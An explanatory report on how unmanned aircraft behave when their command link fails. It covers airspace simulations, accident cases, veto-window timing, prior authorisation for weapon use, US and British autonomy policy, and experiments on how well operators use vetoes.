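They tested it in a simulation of 99 flights by small cargo aircraft to Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas. The other traffic came from recordings of about 4,700 real flights on a morning in January 2022. For each simulated flight, they counted the aircraft that came within 1,000 feet vertically and 5 nautical miles horizontally.

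| Direction of arrival | Median, ordinary route | Median, standard lost-link route | Median, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 4 | 4 | Not tested |
| Southwest | 6 | 4 | Not tested |
| Northeast | 6 | 4 | Not tested |
| Southeast | 7 | 8 | 4 |

The standard procedure did at least as well as the ordinary route from three directions. From the southeast, its route was easy to predict but a poor choice, because it sent the aircraft straight over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the busiest airports in the world. A detour around the busy airspace halved the number of conflicts.

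The conflict counts are a rough measure of how much work a lost link would create for controllers and other pilots. They do not count near-collisions, because the recorded aircraft could not move out of the way as real ones would. The same route produced anywhere from zero to eight conflicts, depending on the traffic.

The simulation also assumed that the aircraft could land automatically with the most demanding type of instrument landing system, because nobody on board could look for the runway. Sakakeeny and colleagues note that no landing system was certified for routine use without a crew. The last step of DO-400's procedure therefore still depends on equipment that is not certified for that use.

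### How controllers learn that the link has failed

Pilots are expected to talk to controllers over the aircraft's radio, which they reach through the command link, so losing the link can also cut off that conversation. The aircraft signals the failure by changing its transponder code, the four-digit number shown on a controller's display, to 7400.

In its *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), CANSO asked ICAO to designate transponder code 7400 for unmanned aircraft that have lost their command link. Aircraft already use 7600 for a radio failure and 7700 for an emergency, but an unmanned aircraft with a lost link may still be flying normally. A separate code also lets the aircraft report a further problem, such as an engine failure. Under an FAA notice, controllers should expect 7400 from most unmanned aircraft but 7600 from the Global Hawk,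 whose software did not yet support the new code.

The code doesn't give the controller the fallback route. The UAS in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019) recommended that controllers have easy access to these routes when they need them, and that flight plans list the pilot station's telephone number. The pilot can then explain by phone what the aircraft will do next.

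Diotalevi points out that the collision-avoidance system stays active after a link loss, so the unmanned aircraft may turn away from a military aircraft sent to take a closer look. The interceptor's crew could mistake this for an attempt to escape, which is one reason the panel has drafted a warning about it.

### Rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight

A pilot who can see a small drone can at least watch where it goes after the link fails. For flights beyond visual line of sight, the operator has to show beforehand that the fallback is acceptable.

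In the United States, operators under Part 107 need a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight. Ljungren and McLaughlin's project used its automatic responses as part of the safety case for such a waiver. Large unmanned aircraft have generally flown under individual authorisations that contain their lost-link procedures. In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, that would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight without individual waivers.

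The FAA also sets requirements for the command link when it certifies an aircraft design. Its criteria for the Matternet M2, a delivery drone that it certified in 2022, require the aircraft to take a predetermined action automatically if it loses the link. The flight manual must specify the minimum link quality at which the pilot still has assured control.

European rules require drones in the lowest-risk "open" category to stay within sight. Flights beyond sight normally fall into the "specific" category, where the operator must either obtain an authorisation based on a risk assessment or declare compliance with a standard scenario. Drones in several classes must have a reliable way to recover a lost data link or end the flight with less danger to others. The rules leave the choice of timeout largely to manufacturers and operators.

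### PX4's default settings

PX4, the open-source autopilot that holds before responding to most failures, shows how much depends on these choices. It treats the signal from a hand-held controller separately from the data link to a ground-station computer. Its documented defaults for a multirotor are:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Time without a controller signal before it counts as lost | 0.5 seconds |
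| Action after losing the controller signal | Return |
| Time without the data link before it counts as lost | 10 seconds |
| Action after losing the data link | None |
| Hold before a failure response | 5 seconds |
| Minimum height for a return | 60 metres above the take-off point |

If the controller signal disappears, the drone waits half a second, hovers for five seconds, climbs to 60 metres if necessary, flies back and lands. The user may have no way to override this response during the hover, in which case the hover mainly gives the signal more time to recover.

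If a drone flying a programmed route loses only its data link, PX4 by default registers the loss after ten seconds but continues the route. This is sensible when a hobby pilot's tablet crashes and the hand-held controller still works, but it could be dangerous on a flight beyond visual line of sight where the data link is the only connection. The operator of such a flight has to choose a fallback action as well as a timeout.

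The return height also needs checking. A drone that takes off in a valley and crosses an 80-metre ridge may hit the ridge if it returns at 60 metres, unless its sensors or a terrain map prevent this.

### Accidents after a lost link

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot transferred control to a second console that a colleague had been using for the camera. On that console, a lever that had adjusted the camera now controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in the cut-off position, so the engine stopped. The pilot had not followed the checklist, which required matching the levers before the transfer.

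The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The crew shut down the ground transmitter to start the lost-link fallback, which was meant to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course. Without engine power, the aircraft could not climb. It sank out of radio range and crashed, injuring nobody.

The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the missed checklist and to the absence of an instructor, without whom the pilot was not permitted to fly. It also cited earlier, unresolved console failures. The fallback didn't stop the engine, but it was unsuitable for an aircraft without power. Starting it also cut the direct link that the crew might have used to identify the fault and restart the engine. The Board later recommended a way to restart the engine without that link during a lost-link flight.

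A fallback can also fail to run. In August 2010, a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its software should have brought it back, but the helicopter flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington. Operators restored the link through another control station and landed it safely. The Navy attributed the failure to a software problem. Testing a fallback therefore has to include cutting the link in flight and checking that the aircraft changes course.

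In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a jet-powered combat drone, over eastern Ukraine, and the wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory. Many analysts think the drone's operators had lost control of it and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, but Russia has not published an explanation. If the analysts are right, the drone either had no working fallback or could not carry it out.

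Fallbacks can also become outdated during an ordinary flight. A return route that was safe at dawn may lead through a storm by noon, or to a runway that has closed. The pilot cannot correct the stored route once the link fails, so the pilot station should check it against current weather, fuel and airspace while the link still works, and prompt the pilot to replace it when necessary.

### When the link fails during a veto window

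If the link fails while a veto window is open, the aircraft has two timers running. Suppose it proposes a detour around a storm and gives the pilot 60 seconds to object, and its lost-link decision time is 30 seconds. If the link fails 40 seconds into the window, the veto countdown ends at 60 seconds, but the aircraft doesn't declare the link lost until 70. A simple timeout would start the detour while no veto could reach the aircraft.

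With a decision time of 240 seconds, a 60-second veto window always closes before a link failure during the window can trigger the lost-link state. The veto timer therefore has to respond as soon as the system detects an interruption. For example, the aircraft and the pilot station can exchange short messages every second, and when several go missing, the system can stop treating the pilot's silence as evidence of consent.

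The aircraft can then treat the pending action in three ways.

| Response | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The action is optional or could do serious harm | The hazard behind the proposal remains |
| Freeze | The aircraft can safely wait for the link | The hazard gets closer and the evidence gets older |
| Execute | The action would be justified without any pilot | The pilot may have had a good reason to object |

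No single fallback is right for every action. Cancelling a detour around a storm may send the aircraft into it, while executing a payload release could drop the payload on someone the pilot had just noticed. Freezing avoids both mistakes for a while.

The best general rule is to postpone the action until the link recovers or the last safe moment to start arrives. If the link is still down at that point, the aircraft should check its evidence again and act only if prior authorisation covers the action without a reachable pilot. Otherwise it should cancel. In the storm example, the aircraft has to start turning within three minutes of proposing the detour. If the link fails after 40 seconds, it can wait up to 140 seconds longer and then take the detour. The aircraft should cancel a weapon release as soon as the link fails, unless separate rules and a prior human decision permit it.

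This rule also covers a veto that the aircraft never received. The pilot may have sent one just as the link failed, so silence does not mean that nobody objected. The aircraft can still avoid the storm, because that detour never depended on the pilot's silence, but an optional change of route has no similar justification.

Controllers expect an aircraft with a lost link to follow its clearance and then its published fallback, and they may not know about the pending proposal. This is another reason to limit what the aircraft may execute. A proposed detour that only saves fuel should therefore lapse. If the aircraft has to leave its expected route to avoid a storm, it should make the smallest safe change and then rejoin the route.

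The lost-link state may also begin while the aircraft is waiting. If the fallback calls for a hold and the frozen proposal calls for a turn south, separate programs controlling the two could send conflicting commands. One program should make the final decision. Its priorities should be, in order, keeping the aircraft under control, avoiding collisions and terrain, avoiding other hazards such as storms, following the fallback route, and carrying out the mission.

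A brief interruption may end before the veto window closes. In the earlier timing example, the pilot had 20 seconds and about 88% of intended vetoes arrived in time. If a five-second gap delayed the notice and the countdown kept running, only about 75% would arrive in time. The aircraft should extend the countdown by five seconds if the hazard allows.

### Who is in charge when the link returns

Even when the signal is working again, ICAO's volume requires the remote pilot to act to regain control and return the system from the lost-link state to the nominal state. Until the pilot does so, the aircraft should continue its fallback.

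If the aircraft stays on its fallback route when the link returns, the pilot has time to find out where it is, what it has done and how much fuel is left. The pilot also has to agree the next step with the controller, who may have moved other traffic to make room for the fallback. An aircraft that returned to its old route as soon as the signal came back could turn into that traffic. If the link were unstable, it might also switch back and forth between the two routes.

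Before carrying out a frozen proposal after the link returns, the aircraft should recheck its evidence and send a new notice with a full veto window, rather than resume the old countdown. If the action has already begun, the pilot needs an abort option and a display of what aborting would do. If the aircraft is halfway through a turn around a storm, for example, the safest response may be to finish the turn.

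Messages sent before the link failed may arrive late. ICAO's volume requires the link system to use time stamps when sequencing messages, which helps the aircraft recognise old commands. The aircraft should discard a late approval, because circumstances may have changed since the pilot gave it. A late veto should still stop the action if it hasn't started and stopping it is safe. If the action is already under way, the aircraft should ask the pilot whether to abort.

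The link may also return through another station, as it did with the Fire Scout. ICAO's volume requires the aircraft to be able to confirm at any time that an authorised station controls it. The new pilot may never have seen the original proposal, so the new station should show any pending actions and earlier vetoes before offering control. If the pilot isn't ready to take over, the aircraft can keep following the fallback, which the air traffic controller is already planning for.

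## Authority given in advance, and the rules for weapons

An aircraft that loses its command link has only the permissions it was given earlier. A standing instruction to avoid dangerous weather may be enough for a detour around a storm. A weapon release needs a much narrower permission, and governments disagree about whether permission given in advance can replace a person's decision at the time.

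### The parts of a prior authorisation

Suppose a pilot has found a missile launcher on a country road and expects the enemy to jam the aircraft's control link near it. A usable permission to attack the launcher would have six parts.

| Part | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | The mission commander, in a signed order | Nobody is answerable, or an enemy forges the order |
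| Which actions | One attack with one missile | The aircraft attacks again after a miss |
| Where | A two-kilometre stretch of road | The aircraft follows the launcher into a village |
| Against what | The launcher that the pilot marked at 14:02 | The aircraft attacks a similar vehicle |
| Until when | 14:07 | The aircraft acts on old information |
| How it ends early | A stop order, or the loss of a renewal signal | A change of mind has no effect |

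The aircraft has to check each limit by itself, because the link may be down when the limit matters. It can easily compare its position with a boundary or the time with a deadline. But it can't reliably measure whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which a trained officer can judge. The commander therefore has to add a measurable limit, such as no people within 100 metres, and accept that the aircraft will sometimes get it wrong.

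Air-defence crews have long worked under permissions given in advance. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Even under "weapons free", a crew can still notice that an approaching aircraft looks like an airliner. Software needs narrower limits than a crew because it can detect only what its designers prepared it to detect.

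### Why a permission goes stale

A permission depends on what its author knew at the time. Suppose there is a 98% chance that attacking the launcher is right when the pilot marks it. Each minute there is also a 0.5% chance of a change that makes the attack wrong, such as a bus stopping nearby. After t minutes, the chance that the attack is still right is roughly

0.98 × e^(−0.005t)

With the costs in the earlier strike example, the aircraft should attack only if this chance is above about 95%. It falls to that level after just under six minutes. If the chance of such a change is 5% a minute, as it might be on a busy road, the permission lasts only about 34 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show why one standard expiry time won't suit every target.

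The aircraft can check some of this by looking again before it attacks. Its camera may show that the launcher hasn't moved and the road is empty, but it can't show that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago, that friendly troops have captured the launcher, or that the commander has decided to leave it alone. The expiry time has to account for these changes, so a commander who knows that a ceasefire starts at 15:00 should make every permission end before then.

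### Withdrawing a permission when the link is down

If a stop order is the only way to withdraw a permission, an enemy who jams the link keeps the permission in force. The commander may know that the attack has become a mistake but be unable to prevent it.

| Design | Effect of jamming | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The permission lasts until a stop order arrives | Nobody can withdraw it | The aircraft may attack hours later |
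| The permission ends at a fixed time | Nobody can withdraw it before then | The commander has to guess how long it will stay valid |
| The permission lapses unless the pilot station renews it | It ends soon after the link fails | An enemy can prevent the attack by jamming |

With the renewal design, the pilot station could every second send a signal that keeps the permission valid for the next 30 seconds. If the commander changes their mind during a link failure, the permission expires within 30 seconds. But under the earlier model of signal gaps, about 5% of short interruptions would cancel a permission the commander still wanted.

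A renewal signal should also depend on a person. If the station sends it automatically while the pilot is asleep, it shows only that the station is working.

Renewal has a serious drawback for an aircraft sent to destroy a jammer, because the target could stop the attack by blocking the renewal signal. A short fixed expiry would suit that mission better. For an aircraft circling over a town for an hour, anything weaker than renewal would be hard to justify.

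### Mission orders from the Naval Postgraduate School

Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, developed a way to write such permissions for US Navy vehicles. They worked for the Naval Postgraduate School and the arms manufacturer Raytheon, which sponsored the project. Their method has three steps:

1. Write the mission order in a formal vocabulary that people can understand and software can read.
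2. Check the order for logical contradictions.
3. Run it in a simulation, and revise it until it is ready to use.

The second step could catch an order for a vehicle to attack inside an area where another line forbids weapons. It can't establish that the area is empty or that the target is what the commander thinks it is.

They applied the method to four missions of increasing difficulty: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates attacking a merchant ship, and responding to a hospital ship that appears to be a warship. From these they derived four levels of qualification for unmanned vehicles, similar to those sailors earn.

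| Level | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|
| 1, Basic | Use lifesaving force in close coordination with the commander |
| 2, Intermediate | Use lifesaving force far from the commander |
| 3, Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force on long missions, with restraint throughout |
| 4, Operational standard | Use lifesaving or lethal force where an enemy interferes or deceives |

In the hospital-ship mission, an enemy makes the ship appear to transmit a warship's signals. In one version, a robot swarm reacts immediately and attacks a friendly or neutral ship, which Brutzman and colleagues classify as a war crime. In the other, constraints in the order prevent an automatic counterattack. At level 4, a person must confirm the target's identity and authorise lethal force.

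This safeguard is sensible, but the method still relies heavily on communication. If jamming prevents the person from confirming the target, the vehicle cannot counterattack. Brutzman and colleagues conclude that well-defined orders and secure messages make it possible to maintain human control at long range, even when an enemy disrupts communications. That is reasonable if control includes the option of having the vehicle hold its fire. It would be much too optimistic if it meant that a commander can always reach the vehicle, and simulations of four missions can't show how well the orders would work at sea.

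The secure messages combine digital signatures with encryption, and a proposed shared ledger would detect lost messages. These measures would help a vehicle reject a forged attack order. They can't deliver a genuine stop order if the link is jammed, so the vehicle's authority to attack would still need an expiry time.

### The 2012 American rule for lost communications

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. It treats a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, the weapon can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only what an operator has already picked out. A missile that steers itself towards an aircraft chosen by the pilot is therefore usually semi-autonomous.

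Under the 2012 text, if communications degrade or fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage individual targets or specific target groups that an authorised human operator has not already selected. An aircraft that loses its link after the pilot marks a launcher may therefore still attack that launcher, but it may not select and attack another.

This clause has no expiry time, though another requires weapons to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. The phrase "specific target groups" is also somewhat ambiguous. Four tanks that the pilot has seen in a field are clearly a specific group, but "any tank in this valley" describes a type of target and could include tanks that nobody has seen.

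The rule also allowed exceptions. Weapons that met it could go through the ordinary approval process, while those that didn't needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the requirements of that senior review, except for the legal review. A provision in ETO Agora, an online archive of AI legislation, would require the department to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive.

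### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text. The changes that matter most for prior authorisation are these:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same |
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that weapons meet the requirements | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
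| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't meet those limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Semi-autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | On unmanned platforms, must not choose new targets after losing communications | Must have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously |
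| Supervised autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Local defence of crewed installations and platforms, without targeting people | Targets must be equipment; the defence may be networked and may protect unmanned vehicles |
| Operator's interface | Easy for trained operators to understand | Also indicates, for example, who performs which action |

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the first version, compared the two versions in *NOTEWORTHY*. He considers "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure", but the limits on engagements became stricter. In his reading, the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

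The small change from "seek" to "obtain" helps clarify what should happen at a timeout. A weapon that asks for input and gets no answer has sought input without obtaining it. Under the newer wording, a weapon that can't finish within its limits may not treat silence as permission to continue, and must end the engagement by default. The older wording was probably meant to require the same thing, but a designer could have read it less strictly.

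For semi-autonomous weapons, how the corresponding clause applies now depends on whether the weapon has any autonomous mode. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it needs senior review. In most cases the result should be similar to that of the 2012 rule, but the older wording had the advantage of giving designers a direct statement of what must not happen when communications fail.

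The rules for supervised weapons changed more. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition of autonomous weapons, which includes operator-supervised ones. Once activated, these can engage targets without further input, although an operator can override them. This is a form of management by exception, but the weapon doesn't have to signal each target and wait before engaging, so it need not have a veto window.

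Under the 2012 text, the exemption for supervised weapons covered places with people on site, who could shut down a faulty weapon by hand. Scharre points out that the 2023 text no longer requires people on site. An operator who is elsewhere can stop the weapon only through a communications link, which has the weakness already described. The clause on defending unmanned vehicles also drops the requirement that the weapon be responding to urgent or overwhelming attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption makes armed robots easier to develop.

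Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator". The change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The organisation objects more broadly that a department policy with waivers is a poor substitute for national law and an international treaty.

Under the 2023 text, a weapon that already has senior approval also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Approval to attack ships in open water therefore shouldn't carry over to a crowded harbour.

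### Why the directive doesn't require a human in the loop

The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, and how much is appropriate depends on the weapon and its use. At the UN talks in 2018, the US government explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of the weapon. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by choosing an area, a type of target and a time limit, then let the weapon select a target within those limits.

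A rule requiring human approval at the last moment would prohibit weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Many ordinary missiles cannot receive new instructions after launch. A ship facing many missiles at once may have only seconds to intercept them, and a person may not be able to approve each shot in that time.

The drawback of this flexibility is that two reviewers could approve very different weapons under the same words. "Appropriate" does not specify a minimum number of seconds, a required level of knowledge or a fixed point at which a person must decide. Campaigners want the stronger standard of meaningful human control, but its definition is also disputed.

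### New doctrine and a missing update in 2026

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on selecting targets in April 2026 but did not announce the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

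"Human monitoring" could describe a pilot with a 30-second veto, or one who learns of the attack afterwards. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. Since the passage is about the future, it isn't evidence that American forces already use weapons this way. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, and Directive 3000.09 allows other arrangements.

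The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also aims to prevent companies from disabling military AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that objected to an attack would therefore be unable to withdraw the permission for it.

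A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid revision if the new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In late July, with the update pending, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still couldn't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

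The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new directive seems to have become public by early December. Vincent's article of 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), describes plans for a new military command but does not mention a new directive. This is weak evidence, because the article was about something else and the Pentagon could have revised the policy without publishing it. The 2023 version is still the best available guide to the American rules.

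Weapons projects may also not follow existing guidance closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, but without monitoring, people may not notice when a system no longer meets the conditions of its approval.

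### The British position and the UN talks

British policy also allows a person to exercise control in advance. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervision in real time or limits that people set beforehand. The ministry ruled out weapons without such involvement, but it didn't require a person to approve every attack.

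The original version of Britain's Brimstone missile could search for armoured vehicles by itself within an area the crew had chosen, and destroy itself if it found none. Britain later added laser guidance so that a crew could mark one particular vehicle. This was better suited to Afghanistan, where military and civilian vehicles often used the same roads.

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, a response by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to the 2023 American directive, listed Britain and the United States among the countries that had resisted negotiating a binding treaty since 2014. British officials have argued that the existing law of war is sufficient.

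The group of experts that leads the talks works by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. In 2023, it reached a non-binding agreement that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. These limits make up most of a prior authorisation. The group then began drafting elements of a possible agreement for a review conference planned for November 2026.

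UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and set 2026 as the target for concluding one. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that a growing number of states and organisations were calling for regulation or a ban. More than a decade of talks had produced no binding treaty by the time the review conference was due to begin.

### Finishing an attack after jamming

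In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of small attack drones. The signal is often weakest near the end of an attack, when the drone flies low and buildings or hills block it. Some drones therefore carry software that can guide them over the last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video image, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the link fails.

The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Results will vary a lot with weather, jamming and pilot skill, but a gain of this size explains the military interest.

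This use fits the 2012 American rule, because a person selected the target before the link failed. The permission also lasts only 20 seconds if the drone flies the last 500 metres at 25 metres per second. In that time, a person could still walk 28 metres, possibly from a safe doorway to the target.

A drone that tracks one vehicle is doing something very different from a drone that searches for another. In a 2021 report on Libya, a UN panel described drones programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, but did not establish that they had killed anyone while operating this way. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. This is an opponent's description of captured equipment, so it needs some caution, and the drone's ability to search doesn't prove that its users rely on it.

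Both sides also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal, so jamming doesn't always make this software necessary. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but while it works, the pilot can call off the attack until the last moment.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

Several air forces are developing uncrewed combat aircraft to accompany crewed ones. The first two designs in the US Air Force's programme, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, began flying in 2025. Air Force officials have said that a person will make decisions about lethal force.

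A test in Australia in December 2025 used management by consent. An uncrewed MQ-28 fired a missile at a target drone after the crew of an E-7A, a command aircraft, authorised the shot. A crewed fighter supplied tracking information.

Such an approval should expire quickly. Two jets closing at a combined 600 metres per second are three kilometres closer after five seconds, and a friendly aircraft may have entered the area. An uncrewed aircraft that loses its link after receiving a five-second approval could still fire within that time if the track remains clear. After that it should hold its fire, and it shouldn't transfer the approval to another target.

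It may be impossible to withdraw permission once the missile has left the aircraft. Some missiles can receive updates in flight, while others rely on their own sensors until the end. The person approving a shot therefore needs to consider the missile's flight time as well as the link to the aircraft. A fighter pilot who is also flying and watching for threats has little attention left for this, which is an argument for having someone in a command aircraft decide.

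### Hard cases

Suppose a drone loses its link in the final 500 metres of an attack, and the truck it is tracking stops beside a group of civilians when the drone is 200 metres, or eight seconds, away. If the drone's software can recognise people and the drone needs three seconds to turn away, it has five seconds to detect them. If it does, it should abort, even though the pilot selected the truck.

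If the drone can't recognise people, it will continue the attack, so the pilot should have started it only if civilians were very unlikely to appear within 20 seconds. The law supports holding the pilot responsible for that decision. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain and Ukraine but not the United States, requires attackers to take precautions beforehand and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

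When no person is watching, it makes more sense to ask whether the people who launched the drone took reasonable steps to detect such a change, or limited the attack so that a change was unlikely, than to argue that nothing "becomes apparent". The latter reading would give armed forces a legal advantage for using worse cameras.

The order should also include an empty place to bring the drone down if the attack is aborted, and the pilot should check that place before the attack. Otherwise, an armed drone that turns away from a truck could still harm people by crashing into a house.

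Now suppose the truck drives under a bridge and two identical trucks come out. The drone has a 50% chance of following the right one, far below the 95% threshold. The permission covered a particular truck, so it should end when the drone can no longer tell which truck it is.

The case is harder if the launcher crosses the authorised boundary with ten seconds left. The drone should stop at the boundary, even though the road may be empty and the pilot would probably want the attack to continue, because it has no information about why the boundary is there. The boundary may separate the target from a village, or from friendly troops whose position the commander didn't want to store on board. The commander has to accept that some real targets will escape.

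Finally, an enemy may fire a missile at an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link. Releasing decoys or turning away can save the aircraft with little risk to anyone else, so its operators can authorise both in advance. The same reasoning doesn't apply to attacking the missile's launch site, because the site may be next to a clinic and destroying it won't stop a missile already in flight. An unmanned aircraft has no crew to save, so the loss of the aircraft alone can't justify attacking people whom nobody has selected as a target.

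## How well people use a veto

While the command link works, a veto window can add human judgment only if the person watching recognises a bad proposal and stops it in time. In the earlier strike example, a pilot's silence justified the attack only if the pilot would have vetoed at least 57% of wrong proposals. Experiments suggest people can do much better or much worse than this, depending on how busy they are and what they have come to expect from the software.

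### Comparing consent and exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had 12 people look for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. Each person tried manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The software's suggestions were always correct for one group and correct 95% of the time for the other, and the researchers didn't tell either group which to expect.

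Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives, plausibly because it spared people most of the manual work but still made them look at each suggestion before it was carried out. According to Cummings and Mitchell, however, a second study by Ruff's group found no difference. Software that is wrong only once in 20 suggestions also gives each participant few mistakes to catch, so an experiment like this is probably a better test of speed and workload than of vetoes.

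Mixing approval and veto can also cause problems. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, describe a study by Calhoun and colleagues (2011) in which software helped with two linked tasks, assigning sensor jobs to aircraft and planning their routes. People performed both tasks better when the level of automation was the same for each. If an aircraft waits for approval of a new job but starts the resulting route unless somebody objects, a pilot may think that ignoring the route will stop it. Different defaults can still be right for different actions, but the screen has to make clear what will happen each time if the pilot doesn't respond.

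### The MIT experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested a veto window in much more detail, using the simulator with four armed aircraft described earlier. The operator had to destroy enemy air defences on a tight schedule. The 12 participants were aged 20 to 42. Ten were students, and nine were officer trainees or serving Air Force officers. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had flown an unmanned aircraft larger than a hobby model.

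Each participant used one of four versions of the software, so there were only three people per version.

| Version | What the software did | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | The operator |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | Highlighted busy periods on the timeline and suggested delaying some targets | The operator |
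| Super active | Drew the timeline and ran the attacks | The software, unless the operator vetoed |

Only the super active version used management by exception. Up to 30 seconds before an aircraft armed its weapon, a yellow box appeared beside that aircraft's timeline. The box named the target and counted down to the arming, which the operator could cancel from the box. A red box did the same before the aircraft fired. If the operator did nothing and the aircraft was at the scheduled target at the scheduled time, the attack went ahead.

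An operator who missed the first box therefore had a second chance. But each mission had 19 targets to destroy, so 38 boxes could appear in half an hour, about one every 47 seconds. Almost all of them were for attacks that should go ahead.

After about two hours of training, each participant flew two half-hour missions. The quieter one contained 7 unexpected changes, such as a new target or a system failure, and the busier one contained 13. When a change removed a target from the schedule, a red message and a sound alerted the participant, who then had to make sure that no aircraft attacked that target.

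### What the results support

Exception management did well on most measures, although the statistical support varies. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equivalent.

| Measure | Result for exception management | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Highest | In the busier mission, significantly better than the active version (p = 0.032) but not the other two |
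| Time that aircraft spent waiting for attention | Shortest | p = 0.022 against manual, 0.053 against active, 0.078 against passive |
| Understanding of the current situation | Best | p = 0.084 across all versions |
| Ability to predict what would happen next | No better than the others | No significant difference |
| Removed targets destroyed | More than passive and active, fewer than manual | p = 0.878 across all versions |

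The last row matters most for weapons. Across all versions, operators destroyed eight targets that they should have spared, seven of them in the busier mission. Each operator had three chances to make this mistake in the busier mission and two in the quieter one. If every aircraft had reached every such target, the error rates would be about 19% and 4%. The faster tempo had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.034), but the software version did not.

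Mitchell and colleagues summarise this by saying that exception management had "a greater number of catastrophic events", meaning cases where an aircraft destroyed a friendly target. That description fits the comparison with the passive and active versions, but the operators who fired by hand made the most mistakes. The experiment therefore does not show that replacing approval with a veto caused more wrong attacks.

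The experiment was also much too small to rule out a serious difference. With three people per version, the busier mission offered nine chances for error in each. If one version caused errors 10% of the time and the other 30%, and the chances were independent, the worse version would still produce no more errors than the other in about one experiment out of five.

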